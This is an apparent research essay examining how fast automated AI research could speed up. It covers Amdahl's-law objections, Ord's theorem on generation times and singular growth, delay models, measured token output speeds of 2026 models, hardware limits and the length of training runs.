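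Newman argues that such large speed-ups are possible only if almost nothing goes slowly. Besides designing experiments, people developing a model collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. In his experience with Amdahl's law, the parts that stay slow often become a problem after a speed-up of only two. The forecasters answered that an AI with much better judgment about experiments could more than double progress even if half of researchers' time went into implementation that didn't get any faster. Newman replies that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but AI research consists of many different activities, and skill at one won't always make up for slowness in another.

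In the discussion below the post, he gives a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives hardly any help with the remaining 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so even if everything else took no time, research could become at most 100 times faster.

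The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had left out speed. The scenario assumes that by the time a superhuman AI researcher exists, AI systems are at least as good as the best people across the whole job, 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast. More copies might not help with the 10 stubborn activities, but each copy would still do them 30 times as fast. The 1% would shrink to a thirtieth of its size, and the ceiling on the overall speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000.

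Newman agreed that this works where speed and numbers are useful, but he doubted that they could make up for poor quality. If AI systems were bad at deciding which experiments to run, having many very fast ones might not help much, and people might still have to choose. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed makes the same point. Greenblatt answered that the scenario rules this out by definition, because a system that chose experiments badly would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher. If people could do a task in ten years without waiting for anything outside their heads, copies of them running ten times faster could do it in one.

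In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each level had been reached. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that excels at what people with that job title do, whereas the forecasters meant one that can help with everything that goes into making better models. But the broader definition also makes each level harder to reach, so he thought he might have to increase his estimate of how long that would take. Part of his objection therefore still applies at an earlier stage, when AI systems are still bad at some of the work.

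He still doubted the largest speed-ups, though he allowed that his intuition could be wrong. He questioned whether a company could achieve them with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, real-world data and human expertise. He also suspected that improving models involves processes other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data, and he knew of no public account that listed them all. Greenblatt thought the speed-ups in *AI 2027* were too high and its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long. Overall, he expected slower progress than the scenario describes, with a substantial chance of much slower progress.

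Greenblatt's reply is correct for thinking time. If the remaining 1% is reasoning, writing or checking, a machine that does these things 30 times faster raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. If the 1% is waiting for training runs, the ceiling stays at 100. If half of it is waiting, the ceiling is just under 200. Greenblatt recognised that a limit would have to come from something other than the AI's own labour, and wrote that any case against a thousandfold speed-up would have to rest on shortages of computing power. Such a shortage differs slightly from serial depth, because more chips would relieve it.

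A 1% share of waiting is also only an illustration. In the hypothetical 1,000-hour project, waiting took up 40% of the time.

One commenter on Newman's follow-up tried to make the large speed-ups more intuitive by imagining the reverse, a company with the same computing power as OpenAI but with fewer and less able researchers who also think and write code 100 times more slowly. It would presumably make much slower progress, so researchers who are faster, better and more numerous should make much faster progress. But slowing thought down changes the length of a project far more than speeding it up by the same factor. The 1,000-hour project would take 60,400 hours if thinking were 100 times slower, about 60 times as long, but would finish only about two and a half times faster if thinking were 100 times faster. To gain as much from fast researchers as it would lose from slow ones, the company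 would also have to shorten the waits or reduce their number.

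## The middle view: very fast growth, but no date at which it becomes infinite

A single research project can't finish sooner than its waits allow. An intelligence explosion would consist of many rounds of improvement, and waits would also delay the benefit of each round to the next, because a gain can't speed up research until the improved system is in use. Ord's August 2026 paper works out the mathematics behind his middle position.

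### Why continuous equations produce a date

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion are differential equations that relate capability's rate of improvement to its current level. In the common version that Ord starts from, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. If the power is 1, capability grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the power is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

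Suppose the power is 2 and capability starts at 1, initially improving at a rate of 1 per year. It reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half months, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first year, so capability passes every finite level before the year ends. Ord calls this singular growth.

He isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers typically think the equation would stop matching reality before that date, for instance because progress reached a limit. They use it because it might describe the years before then better than an exponential would.

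Growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. To find out which kind an equation gives, Ord adds up the time capability would need to climb through every level. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at capability A, the total time is

∫ dA / f(A), taken from today's capability to infinity

and growth is singular if this total is finite. When f(A) is A × log A, the total is infinite. Capability that starts at 10 then reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three, but there is no date by which it becomes infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this equation more plausible than the singular ones, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

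In continuous models, growth of this kind occurs only under narrow conditions. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 makes growth become infinite at a finite date, while making ideas slightly harder to find makes it slower than exponential. Ord says he would have treated this case as a footnote if he had not also considered how long the feedback takes.

### Why improvement in rounds does not

A continuous equation assumes that every gain, however small, speeds up research immediately, but real feedback has a delay. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation is still good enough there because the steps are so short. In AI development the steps can last months or years, because a better training method, for example, produces a better AI researcher only after someone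 has trained a model with it.

Suppose the earlier equation, in which capability improves at a rate equal to its own square, applies in one-year rounds, so that each year capability rises by the square of its value at the start of that year. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true under any other rule for the size of the gains.

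Capability could become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds themselves kept getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. If T₁ is the generation time of the first round, T₂ that of the second and so on, his theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
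- capability eventually exceeds every finite level as the rounds continue

The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability never exceeds some level, it stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability eventually exceeds every level, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and capability has passed every level by then.

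Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

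The size of the gains matters much less than one would expect. Adding the same amount in every round is enough for singular growth if the rounds shorten fast enough, and no gain, however large, is enough if they don't. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. Growth is not singular in the first, where the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first round and multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Growth is singular in the second, where the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 as long as the first round, and adds only 1/n to capability.

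If capability starts at 1 in both cases, then after four rounds, or about two years, it is a number with 620 digits in the first case and about 3 in the second. Capability does become infinite in the second case, but only after about a hundred years. The theorem describes how growth would continue if it never met a limit, so we can't use it to predict how much capability would grow in the next few years. People have more reason to worry about the first case, even though capability never becomes infinite in it.

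### Solomonoff's four years

The clearest example of singular growth through shorter rounds is a much older model, which Ord credits to Solomonoff. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) estimated when AI would reach a series of milestones, and placed self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. The model describes what could follow. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind this. After the first doubling, these researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The two after that take half a year and a quarter of a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

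As Ord recounts, the computer scientist Hans Moravec later found that the total time is still finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, rather than each generation being twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, ten generations take almost six years, a million take almost 29, and there is no date by which they are all complete.

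In both models, research on faster computers takes only thinking time. Suppose, as an illustration outside Solomonoff's model, that each doubling also includes half a year of waiting that no researcher can shorten, such as the time a factory needs to make the new chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years needed in Solomonoff's model | Years needed with a half-year wait per doubling |
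|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 times | about 3.9 | about 6.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | just under 4 | about 9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | just under 4 | about 14 |

The wait makes little difference at first, because the thinking still takes two years. By the tenth doubling, the thinking takes about a day and a half and the wait still takes half a year. Growth therefore approaches a limit of two doublings a year, which is four times the original rate of one doubling every two years.

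A wait of one day would also remove the date at which growth becomes infinite. But ten doublings would then take four years and ten days, and growth would speed up until it approached one doubling a day. Both waits fall in the same category under Ord's theorem, but in practice the length of the wait matters more than its existence. The first turns an explosion into fast steady growth, while the second would go unnoticed for the first four years.

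### Generation time and doubling time

People often describe AI progress by its doubling time, which Ord defines as the length of a round (the generation time) divided by the number of doublings in that round. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

So a falling doubling time doesn't imply a falling generation time. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and then about 0.4, and continues towards zero. Capability still doesn't become infinite at any date, because only four rounds fit into a year. In Solomonoff's model, every round brings exactly one doubling, so the two times are equal and fall together.

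Accelerating growth therefore doesn't show that a measure will become infinite at some date. In Ord's example, an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite, although under the usual equation any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord adds that you can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the process, and slow growth in one stretch can be made up later. He would like policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

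That information would help show how long growth could keep accelerating. The doubling time is still more useful for estimating how much AI will change in the next year.

### What exactly would become infinite

Ord also points out that modellers seldom agree on what "capability" measures. Many recent models track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. He calls the result a "labour explosion", because the systems become cheaper to run without necessarily becoming more intelligent. He thinks these models probably understate what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making the systems more intelligent.

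Whether growth counts as exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, because Elo is the logarithm of a measure based on those odds. Singular growth would appear on either scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

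Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord says that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

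### How short a round could get

AI development contains feedback loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better training process takes months, and redesigning the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools can take seconds. The software loop could run thousands of times a day, but it changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects an unchanged model that keeps rewriting its own tools to run out of useful changes quickly and then have to wait for improvements from one of the slower loops.

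He thinks AI could shorten each of these loops considerably, but that each would run into steps that need some minimum time. He gives no figure for the minimum, and he argues from plausibility, without measurements of how short any loop has become. However, his formal result requires only that some minimum exists. Even a minimum of one second would prevent growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, and it would be strange if a complete round of AI research could take no time.

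Once the rounds stop shortening, growth depends on how much each round improves capability. If each round adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If each improves capability by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential, which Ord considers quite plausible. For example, if every round improves capability by 50% and AI shortens the rounds from twelve months to three, annual growth rises from a factor of 1.5 to about 5 and stays there.

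Ord describes the resulting explosion in phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. The acceleration ends when sequential steps keep the rounds from getting any shorter. Growth then continues as a much steeper exponential until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. That ceiling could be far below the highest intelligence possible, for instance because of limits on silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

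Ord does not find this reassuring. Even if AI only made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of advances and many of the same dangers. But according to the summary of an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he stresses the "probably".

### The 17-month estimate, with and without a minimum round

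To see how much a minimum round would matter, we need an estimate of how quickly an explosion would otherwise go. Chan and colleagues published one in September 2026. They use a continuous equation for the growth of software quality A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the effective amount of research labour, and λ (the benefit of extra labour) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) mean the same as in the growth model from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption is that once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

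For the values, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the computing power needed for training. Nine doublings take

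4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Under the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow in less than two months. Chan and colleagues say the equation breaks down in the limit because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

Their value for λ is also hard to reconcile with serial steps. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Models of research usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99, and progress would not accelerate. That correction is too pessimistic, because fitting the same data with a lower λ would presumably also give a lower β. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take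 about 82% as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the historical estimates may be too high, since computing power grew along with the research effort and may explain some of the progress. For two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for r includes values below 1.

We can suppose that each doubling requires one round of development, and that a round can't be shorter than some minimum. Setting a minimum is better than adding the wait to every doubling, because today's 4.5 months already include some waiting. The two rows with a minimum are illustrative calculations based on the estimate by Chan and colleagues, who did not make these calculations.

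| Minimum length of a round | Time for nine doublings | Fastest pace compared with today | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 17 months | unlimited | about 19 months |
| 1 month | about 18 months | 4.5 times | never |
| 3 months | about 29 months | 1.5 times | never |

With a three-month minimum, the first two doublings take 4.5 and 3.4 months, as before. The third would have taken 2.6 months without the minimum, so it and every later doubling take three. Progress never exceeds 1.5 times today's pace, which would fit three years of advances into two and is hardly an intelligence explosion. With a one-month minimum, nothing changes until the seventh doubling, and the ninth arrives only about a month later than it would without a minimum. Progress then stays at 4.5 times today's pace, so a year's worth takes a little under three months.

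These figures depend heavily on the assumption of one doubling per round. If a three-month round brought a fourfold improvement, progress could be three times as fast as today, and an eightfold improvement would make it 4.5 times as fast. To reach ten times today's pace, every round would have to improve software quality about a hundredfold. One doubling per round may well be too pessimistic, because at today's pace a company that put all its improvements into one new model a year would gain a factor of about six per round. A much larger AI workforce might find more improvements in each round if there were enough separate, useful work for it, but Trammell doubts that there would be.

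### Other models with a delay

In two other papers from 2026, the gains per round can change. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the equation that Chan and colleagues use. An improvement has to be deployed before it can help, so research labour depends on the software of some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current software. Without the delay, growth becomes infinite after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They prove that with any fixed delay, there is no date at which growth becomes infinite, however high r is.

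But growth never settles to a steady pace either. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had gone through 20 doublings by some late date, it would have gone through about 40 roughly half a year later. A three-month minimum per round holds progress to 1.5 times today's pace if each round produces one doubling. Here the same delay sets no upper limit on the pace, because the larger workforce makes larger gains within each delay. So how much the waits would slow an explosion depends partly on whether researchers can put more improvements into each round.

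The proof also requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so, as the paper notes, it doesn't cover a system with a second, instant feedback channel. Ord's point about fast loops is relevant here, because an instant channel that quickly ran out of useful changes would not make growth become infinite at a finite date.

Li and colleagues also show how much the timing depends on r. They take one of the credible intervals that Chan and colleagues report, turn it into a probability distribution, and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, and there is no delay, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast. An r only slightly above 1 could postpone an explosion by years even if every round were instantaneous.

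Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Doing more research per month makes gains grow faster, but only up to a limit. If the number is 3 and a cycle takes half a year, a small gain can at most triple every half year, however much research a company does.

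Growth can still be very fast within this limit. Burtsev simulates several scenarios in which an improvement takes half a year to affect research, and measures the time from AI with broad human-level competence to AI that is far better. The transition takes 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with weak feedback, and about five and a half months with the strongest feedback he considers. Nobody has measured the real values, so he chose the feedback strengths and the two capability levels to show contrasting outcomes. The shortest of these times is less than the half-year delay itself. This is possible because the AI systems of half a year earlier were already good enough to drive very fast research, so the whole transition could happen before any gain made during it affected research.

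## How fast AI systems can think in sequence

The speed factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 used so far were illustrations. We can estimate real ones for today's language models, because a model reasons by writing tokens one after another, and providers publish how many tokens per second their models produce. We also need an estimate of how many tokens correspond to a day of human research, which is much less certain.

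### Why a chip's clock is the wrong measure

The clock in a graphics chip (GPU) ticks about a billion times a second, millions of times faster than neurons fire, which is up to about 100 times a second. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calls this ratio a misleading guide to how much faster AI thinks than a brain, because a chip does very little in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, just fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks.

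To produce one token, a language model passes the text so far through all its layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the first layer. It can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, because they are available from the start, but it can't generate the fifth token of its answer until it has generated the fourth.

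Erdil estimates that a typical large model running on A100s needs about 20 milliseconds to generate each token, which allows about 50 tokens per second. Such a model has about 100 layers, each with at least two big matrix multiplications that must happen in sequence. An A100 needs about 100 microseconds for a multiplication that makes good use of the chip, so 200 of them take 20 milliseconds. The chip can work on many users' requests during that time, but this doesn't shorten any user's wait for the next token.

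Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. One reply pointed out that 50 tokens per second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes. Erdil answered that speed means little without quality, since a model can produce random tokens extremely fast, and GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4 but was worse at hard problems.

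Another person replied that people and machines should be compared only on tasks that both can do. A calculator is much faster than a language model at arithmetic, but it has no research speed to compare because it can't do research. Comparing only shared tasks is the right way to settle the dispute, and the definition of the speed factor already requires it. The person who replied expected a language model that could do research by itself to be 10 to 100 times faster than people, unless it needed extensive trial and error.

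### Output speeds in 2026

At standard settings, the leading models still run at about the speed Erdil calculated. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT‑5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Chips have improved since 2024, but providers have presumably used the gains mainly to run larger models and serve more users.

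Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard output speed from the same model. *The Sol Also Rises* puts Claude Opus 4.8's fast mode at about 150 tokens per second and OpenAI's Codex fast mode at about 100. OpenAI's speed of 750 tokens per second requires special chips made by Cerebras. Only selected customers had access to it in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026).

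Smaller models run faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a reduced version of a coding model, also on Cerebras chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Nvidia's new Groq 3 LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. The system served one request at a time, which maximizes speed for a single user. Nvidia's own demonstration showed 10,996 tokens per second.

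The highest figure is over 17,000 tokens per second, which the start-up Taalas claims for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it builds directly into a chip's circuits. *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor for the company, reports about 2,000 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras chips. The contractor acknowledges that the Taalas chip stores the model's parameters so coarsely that its answers are clearly worse.

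### What keeps a single answer slow

One limit is how fast memory can deliver a model's weights (its parameters) to the processor. On an ordinary GPU, most of the weights sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them again for every token. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token and the memory delivers 10 terabytes per second, the model can produce at most 100 tokens per second for one user, however fast the processor does the arithmetic.

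Splitting the model across several chips helps at first, because each chip has less to fetch. But the chips must then exchange results after every layer, which takes longer with more chips (Cerebras, 2026). Beyond some point, adding chips makes a single answer slower. Cerebras sells an alternative to GPUs, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way. But Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, seems to agree about the memory problem, since it paid $20 billion in a deal for Groq's technology, which, like Cerebras's, keeps the weights on the processor chip.

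Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores. GPT‑5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so the company splits the model's layers, in order, across different wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. At the peak rate Cerebras gives, a wafer could read its whole memory in about two microseconds. At 750 tokens per second, a token takes about 1,300 microseconds, so reading memory would take only a small part of that time even if dozens of wafers did it in turn. Most of the rest probably goes into computing the layers in order and passing results along.

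The drawback of this design is low memory capacity. Tom's Hardware notes that each Groq chip holds about 500 megabytes, while one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes. Gemma 4 31B already needs about 62 Groq chips, and a large frontier model would need more than a thousand, spread over several racks. Nvidia did not say how fast such a model would run, so we can't assume the speeds measured on small models carry over.

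Developers could also use fewer layers, but the model would then usually be less capable. Speculative decoding avoids some of the sequential work without this loss. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it normally takes to produce one; otherwise, it has to continue from the first mistake.

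### From tokens to a speed factor

The 500,000 tokens per working day that Chan and colleagues used to estimate OpenAI's AI workforce also give a rough speed factor. Spread over eight hours, they come to about 17.4 tokens for each second of human work, so

speed factor ≈ output tokens per second / 17.4

Chan and colleagues estimate a range of 50,000 to 5 million tokens per day. The table shows the speed factor for each figure and, for the central one, how long the machine would take to write out a working year of thought.

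| Tokens per second | Example | Factor at 50,000 tokens a day | Factor at 500,000 | Factor at 5 million | Working year at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard | 31 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 27 days |
| 100 | Codex, fast mode | 58 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 14 days |
| 750 | GPT‑5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 430 | 43 | 4.3 | 46 hours |
| 1,000 | GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark | 580 | 58 | 5.8 | 35 hours |
| 3,431 | Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 hours |
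| 17,000 | Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 9,800 | 980 | 98 | 2 hours |

The factors for the small models are hypothetical. Llama 3.1 8B can't do a year of AI research at any speed, so the last row only shows what a capable model could do if it ran that fast.

The 500,000-token figure comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks first published in November 2024. The models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, but this doesn't mean they achieved as much as a good researcher would have in the same time. Those models are now old, and newer ones often reason at much greater length before they act, which lowers the speed factor unless the extra reasoning saves work later. If a day of human work took 5 million tokens, a model running at standard speed would think at about a third of human speed. Because it doesn't sleep, it would still get through about 1.4 working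 years in a calendar year.

Failed attempts lower the factor too. If a model succeeds at a step only one time in four, it needs four attempts on average, and a factor of 43 falls to about 11. It could make the four attempts at the same time, but only if there is a way to tell which succeeded. A better model, however, may pursue fewer approaches that fail and need fewer tokens than the older models did. I wouldn't put much weight on any single value in the table, but a factor between 3 and 50 seems a reasonable guess for today's frontier models on work they can do reliably.

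Besides writing tokens, an AI agent also has to run programs, search files and wait for the results. In its own tests, Cerebras found that Ultrafast mode completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than standard mode, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster, although it produces tokens up to 14 times faster. If tokens were produced 14 times faster throughout the tests, Amdahl's law implies that producing them had taken about 88% of the time in standard mode on the professional tasks and 92% on the exam questions. With the same proportions, a working year in Ultrafast mode would take between four and five and a half days instead of the 46 hours in the table. AI research would probably be slowed more, because the programs it runs include experiments.

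### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

OpenAI's estimated capacity of 10 trillion tokens a day could support very different workforces. If the total stayed the same at every speed, the company could choose between these options:

| Tokens per second for each copy | Copies running at once | Working days of thought per copy each day |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | about 2.1 million | 9 |
| 750 | about 154,000 | 130 |
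| 17,400 | about 6,700 | 3,000 |

All three produce the same 20 million working days of thought per day, but they differ in how much of it the company can use. Suppose the company can find separate, useful work for only 50,000 researchers, as in the earlier example of Trammell's ceiling. At 54 tokens per second, 50,000 copies do fewer than half a million working days of thought per day, and the company has no use for the other two million copies. At 17,400 tokens per second, the company has only 6,700 copies and can use all of them.

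In practice, total output falls as the speed for each user rises. Once a GPU has fetched part of a model's weights, it can use them for many requests at once, so those requests share the time spent fetching. To give one user faster answers, the provider has to serve fewer users at the same time or buy more chips so that each holds less of the model.

Prices give a rough idea of how much total thinking must be given up for speed. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, as Willison (2026) reported. A fixed budget therefore bought a sixth as many tokens, and because each copy used them 2.5 times faster, the budget could run only a fifteenth as many copies at once. Fast mode for Opus 4.8 costs twice the standard price, so the same budget buys half as many tokens and runs a fifth as many copies. Prices also depend on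 what customers are willing to pay, so the actual cost of providing speed could be quite different.

A company with many separate tasks would therefore run many slow copies, and pay for speed on chains of work that hold up everything else. OpenAI already seems to be doing some of this. According to Help Net Security, it uses Ultrafast mode internally to diagnose technical incidents, where each check depends on the last one's result.

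### Days now, hours later

On current hardware, a model could do a working year of thinking in days, provided it is capable of the work. On the central estimate, this takes about four weeks on standard service, about ten days on Anthropic's fast mode and less than a week on Ultrafast. If each working day of research takes 5 million tokens, even Ultrafast needs 19 days just to write them.

On the central estimate, no frontier model can yet write out a working year of research within 24 hours. Doing so would require about 1,450 tokens per second, twice the speed of Ultrafast, and finishing in two hours would require about 17,400. If research takes only 50,000 tokens per day, Ultrafast could already write out a working year in under five hours. But 50,000 seems too low to me, given how much today's models write when they reason.

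There is little reason to expect AI systems to stop getting faster. The writer Gwern argues that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought, and sees fast chips as a way to develop intuitions about much faster minds. It is harder to say how fast a model built like today's could run within the limits of physics.

In the replies to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier. A model with 175 billion parameters would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100 chip, and the engineer thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that a machine with a quadrillion multipliers would be more than a kilometre across. Light takes several microseconds to cross that distance, which would severely limit how often all the machine's parts could act in step. The engineer replied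 that the machine would consist of many chips with separate clocks, but signals would still need time to travel between them. The engineer also expected companies not to build such a machine, because slower hardware shared by many users is worth more per chip.

By the tokens-per-day estimate, a millionfold speed-up would require about 17 million tokens per second, or one every 58 nanoseconds. A chip like the A100, which runs at 1.4 billion clock cycles per second, completes about 80 cycles in that time, less than one for each layer of a 100-layer model. Adding more chips like this would not make that speed possible. Yudkowsky's case for a millionfold speed-up concerned what physics permits for thinking in general. Reaching it would take chips with much faster clocks, models with far fewer sequential steps, or both.

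A 1,000-fold speedup is much easier, because it leaves 58 microseconds per token, or about 800 ticks per layer. Communication would be the first obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports a 350-nanosecond delay for a signal between two Groq chips. If a model needed two such exchanges per layer, all 200 would take 70 microseconds, which is slightly too long even if the arithmetic took no time. But light crosses a two-metre rack in about 7 nanoseconds, so engineers have a lot of room to shorten the delay.

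At a factor of 10,000, a layer would have about 80 clock ticks. In principle that could be enough, because a chip with enough multipliers can do all the multiplications in a matrix product at once and then add the results in pairs. Adding 10,000 numbers this way takes 14 rounds, so two products in a row need about 30 sequential steps. Each step would have to finish in two or three ticks, including signal travel time. This looks close to the limit for models with today's layer counts and clock speeds, and each copy would need an enormous amount of silicon. A machine at that limit would do a working year of thought in 12 minutes.

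## How much of AI research is waiting for training runs and experiments

An AI that does a year's worth of thinking in a week still has to wait for its experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the share of research time spent waiting. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on this, but they note that training runs can take three months or more. They want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report how much such slow processes hold them back. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from the engineering of training runs, AI companies' spending, and researchers' accounts of their own work.

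### Why training runs last for months

Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the top five in training compute at its release. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. A longer run on the same chips generally produces a better model, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Beyond some length, a company does better to start later. If it wants to release a model on a given date, it can begin early with today's chips and algorithms or begin later with better ones. Suppose that the useful training a company can do per month grows at a steady rate g, and that a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. A run of length T that ends on the release date then achieves an amount of training proportional to

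T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these make g about 1.4 per year, so the best length is about 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, Epoch AI gives a range of roughly 6 to 14 months. It expects actual runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

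By the same formula, the best run length would be much shorter during an explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the company had no new chips, g would be about 11 per year and the best length about a month. A company that began a nine-month run would lose to a rival that waited eight months and then started with far better algorithms. So today's run lengths partly reflect the current pace of progress, and companies would have good reason to shorten them if that pace increased.

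### Why more chips shorten a run only up to a point

A training run is a series of updates to the model, made one after another. For each update, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The calculation goes through the model's layers in order and then back again.

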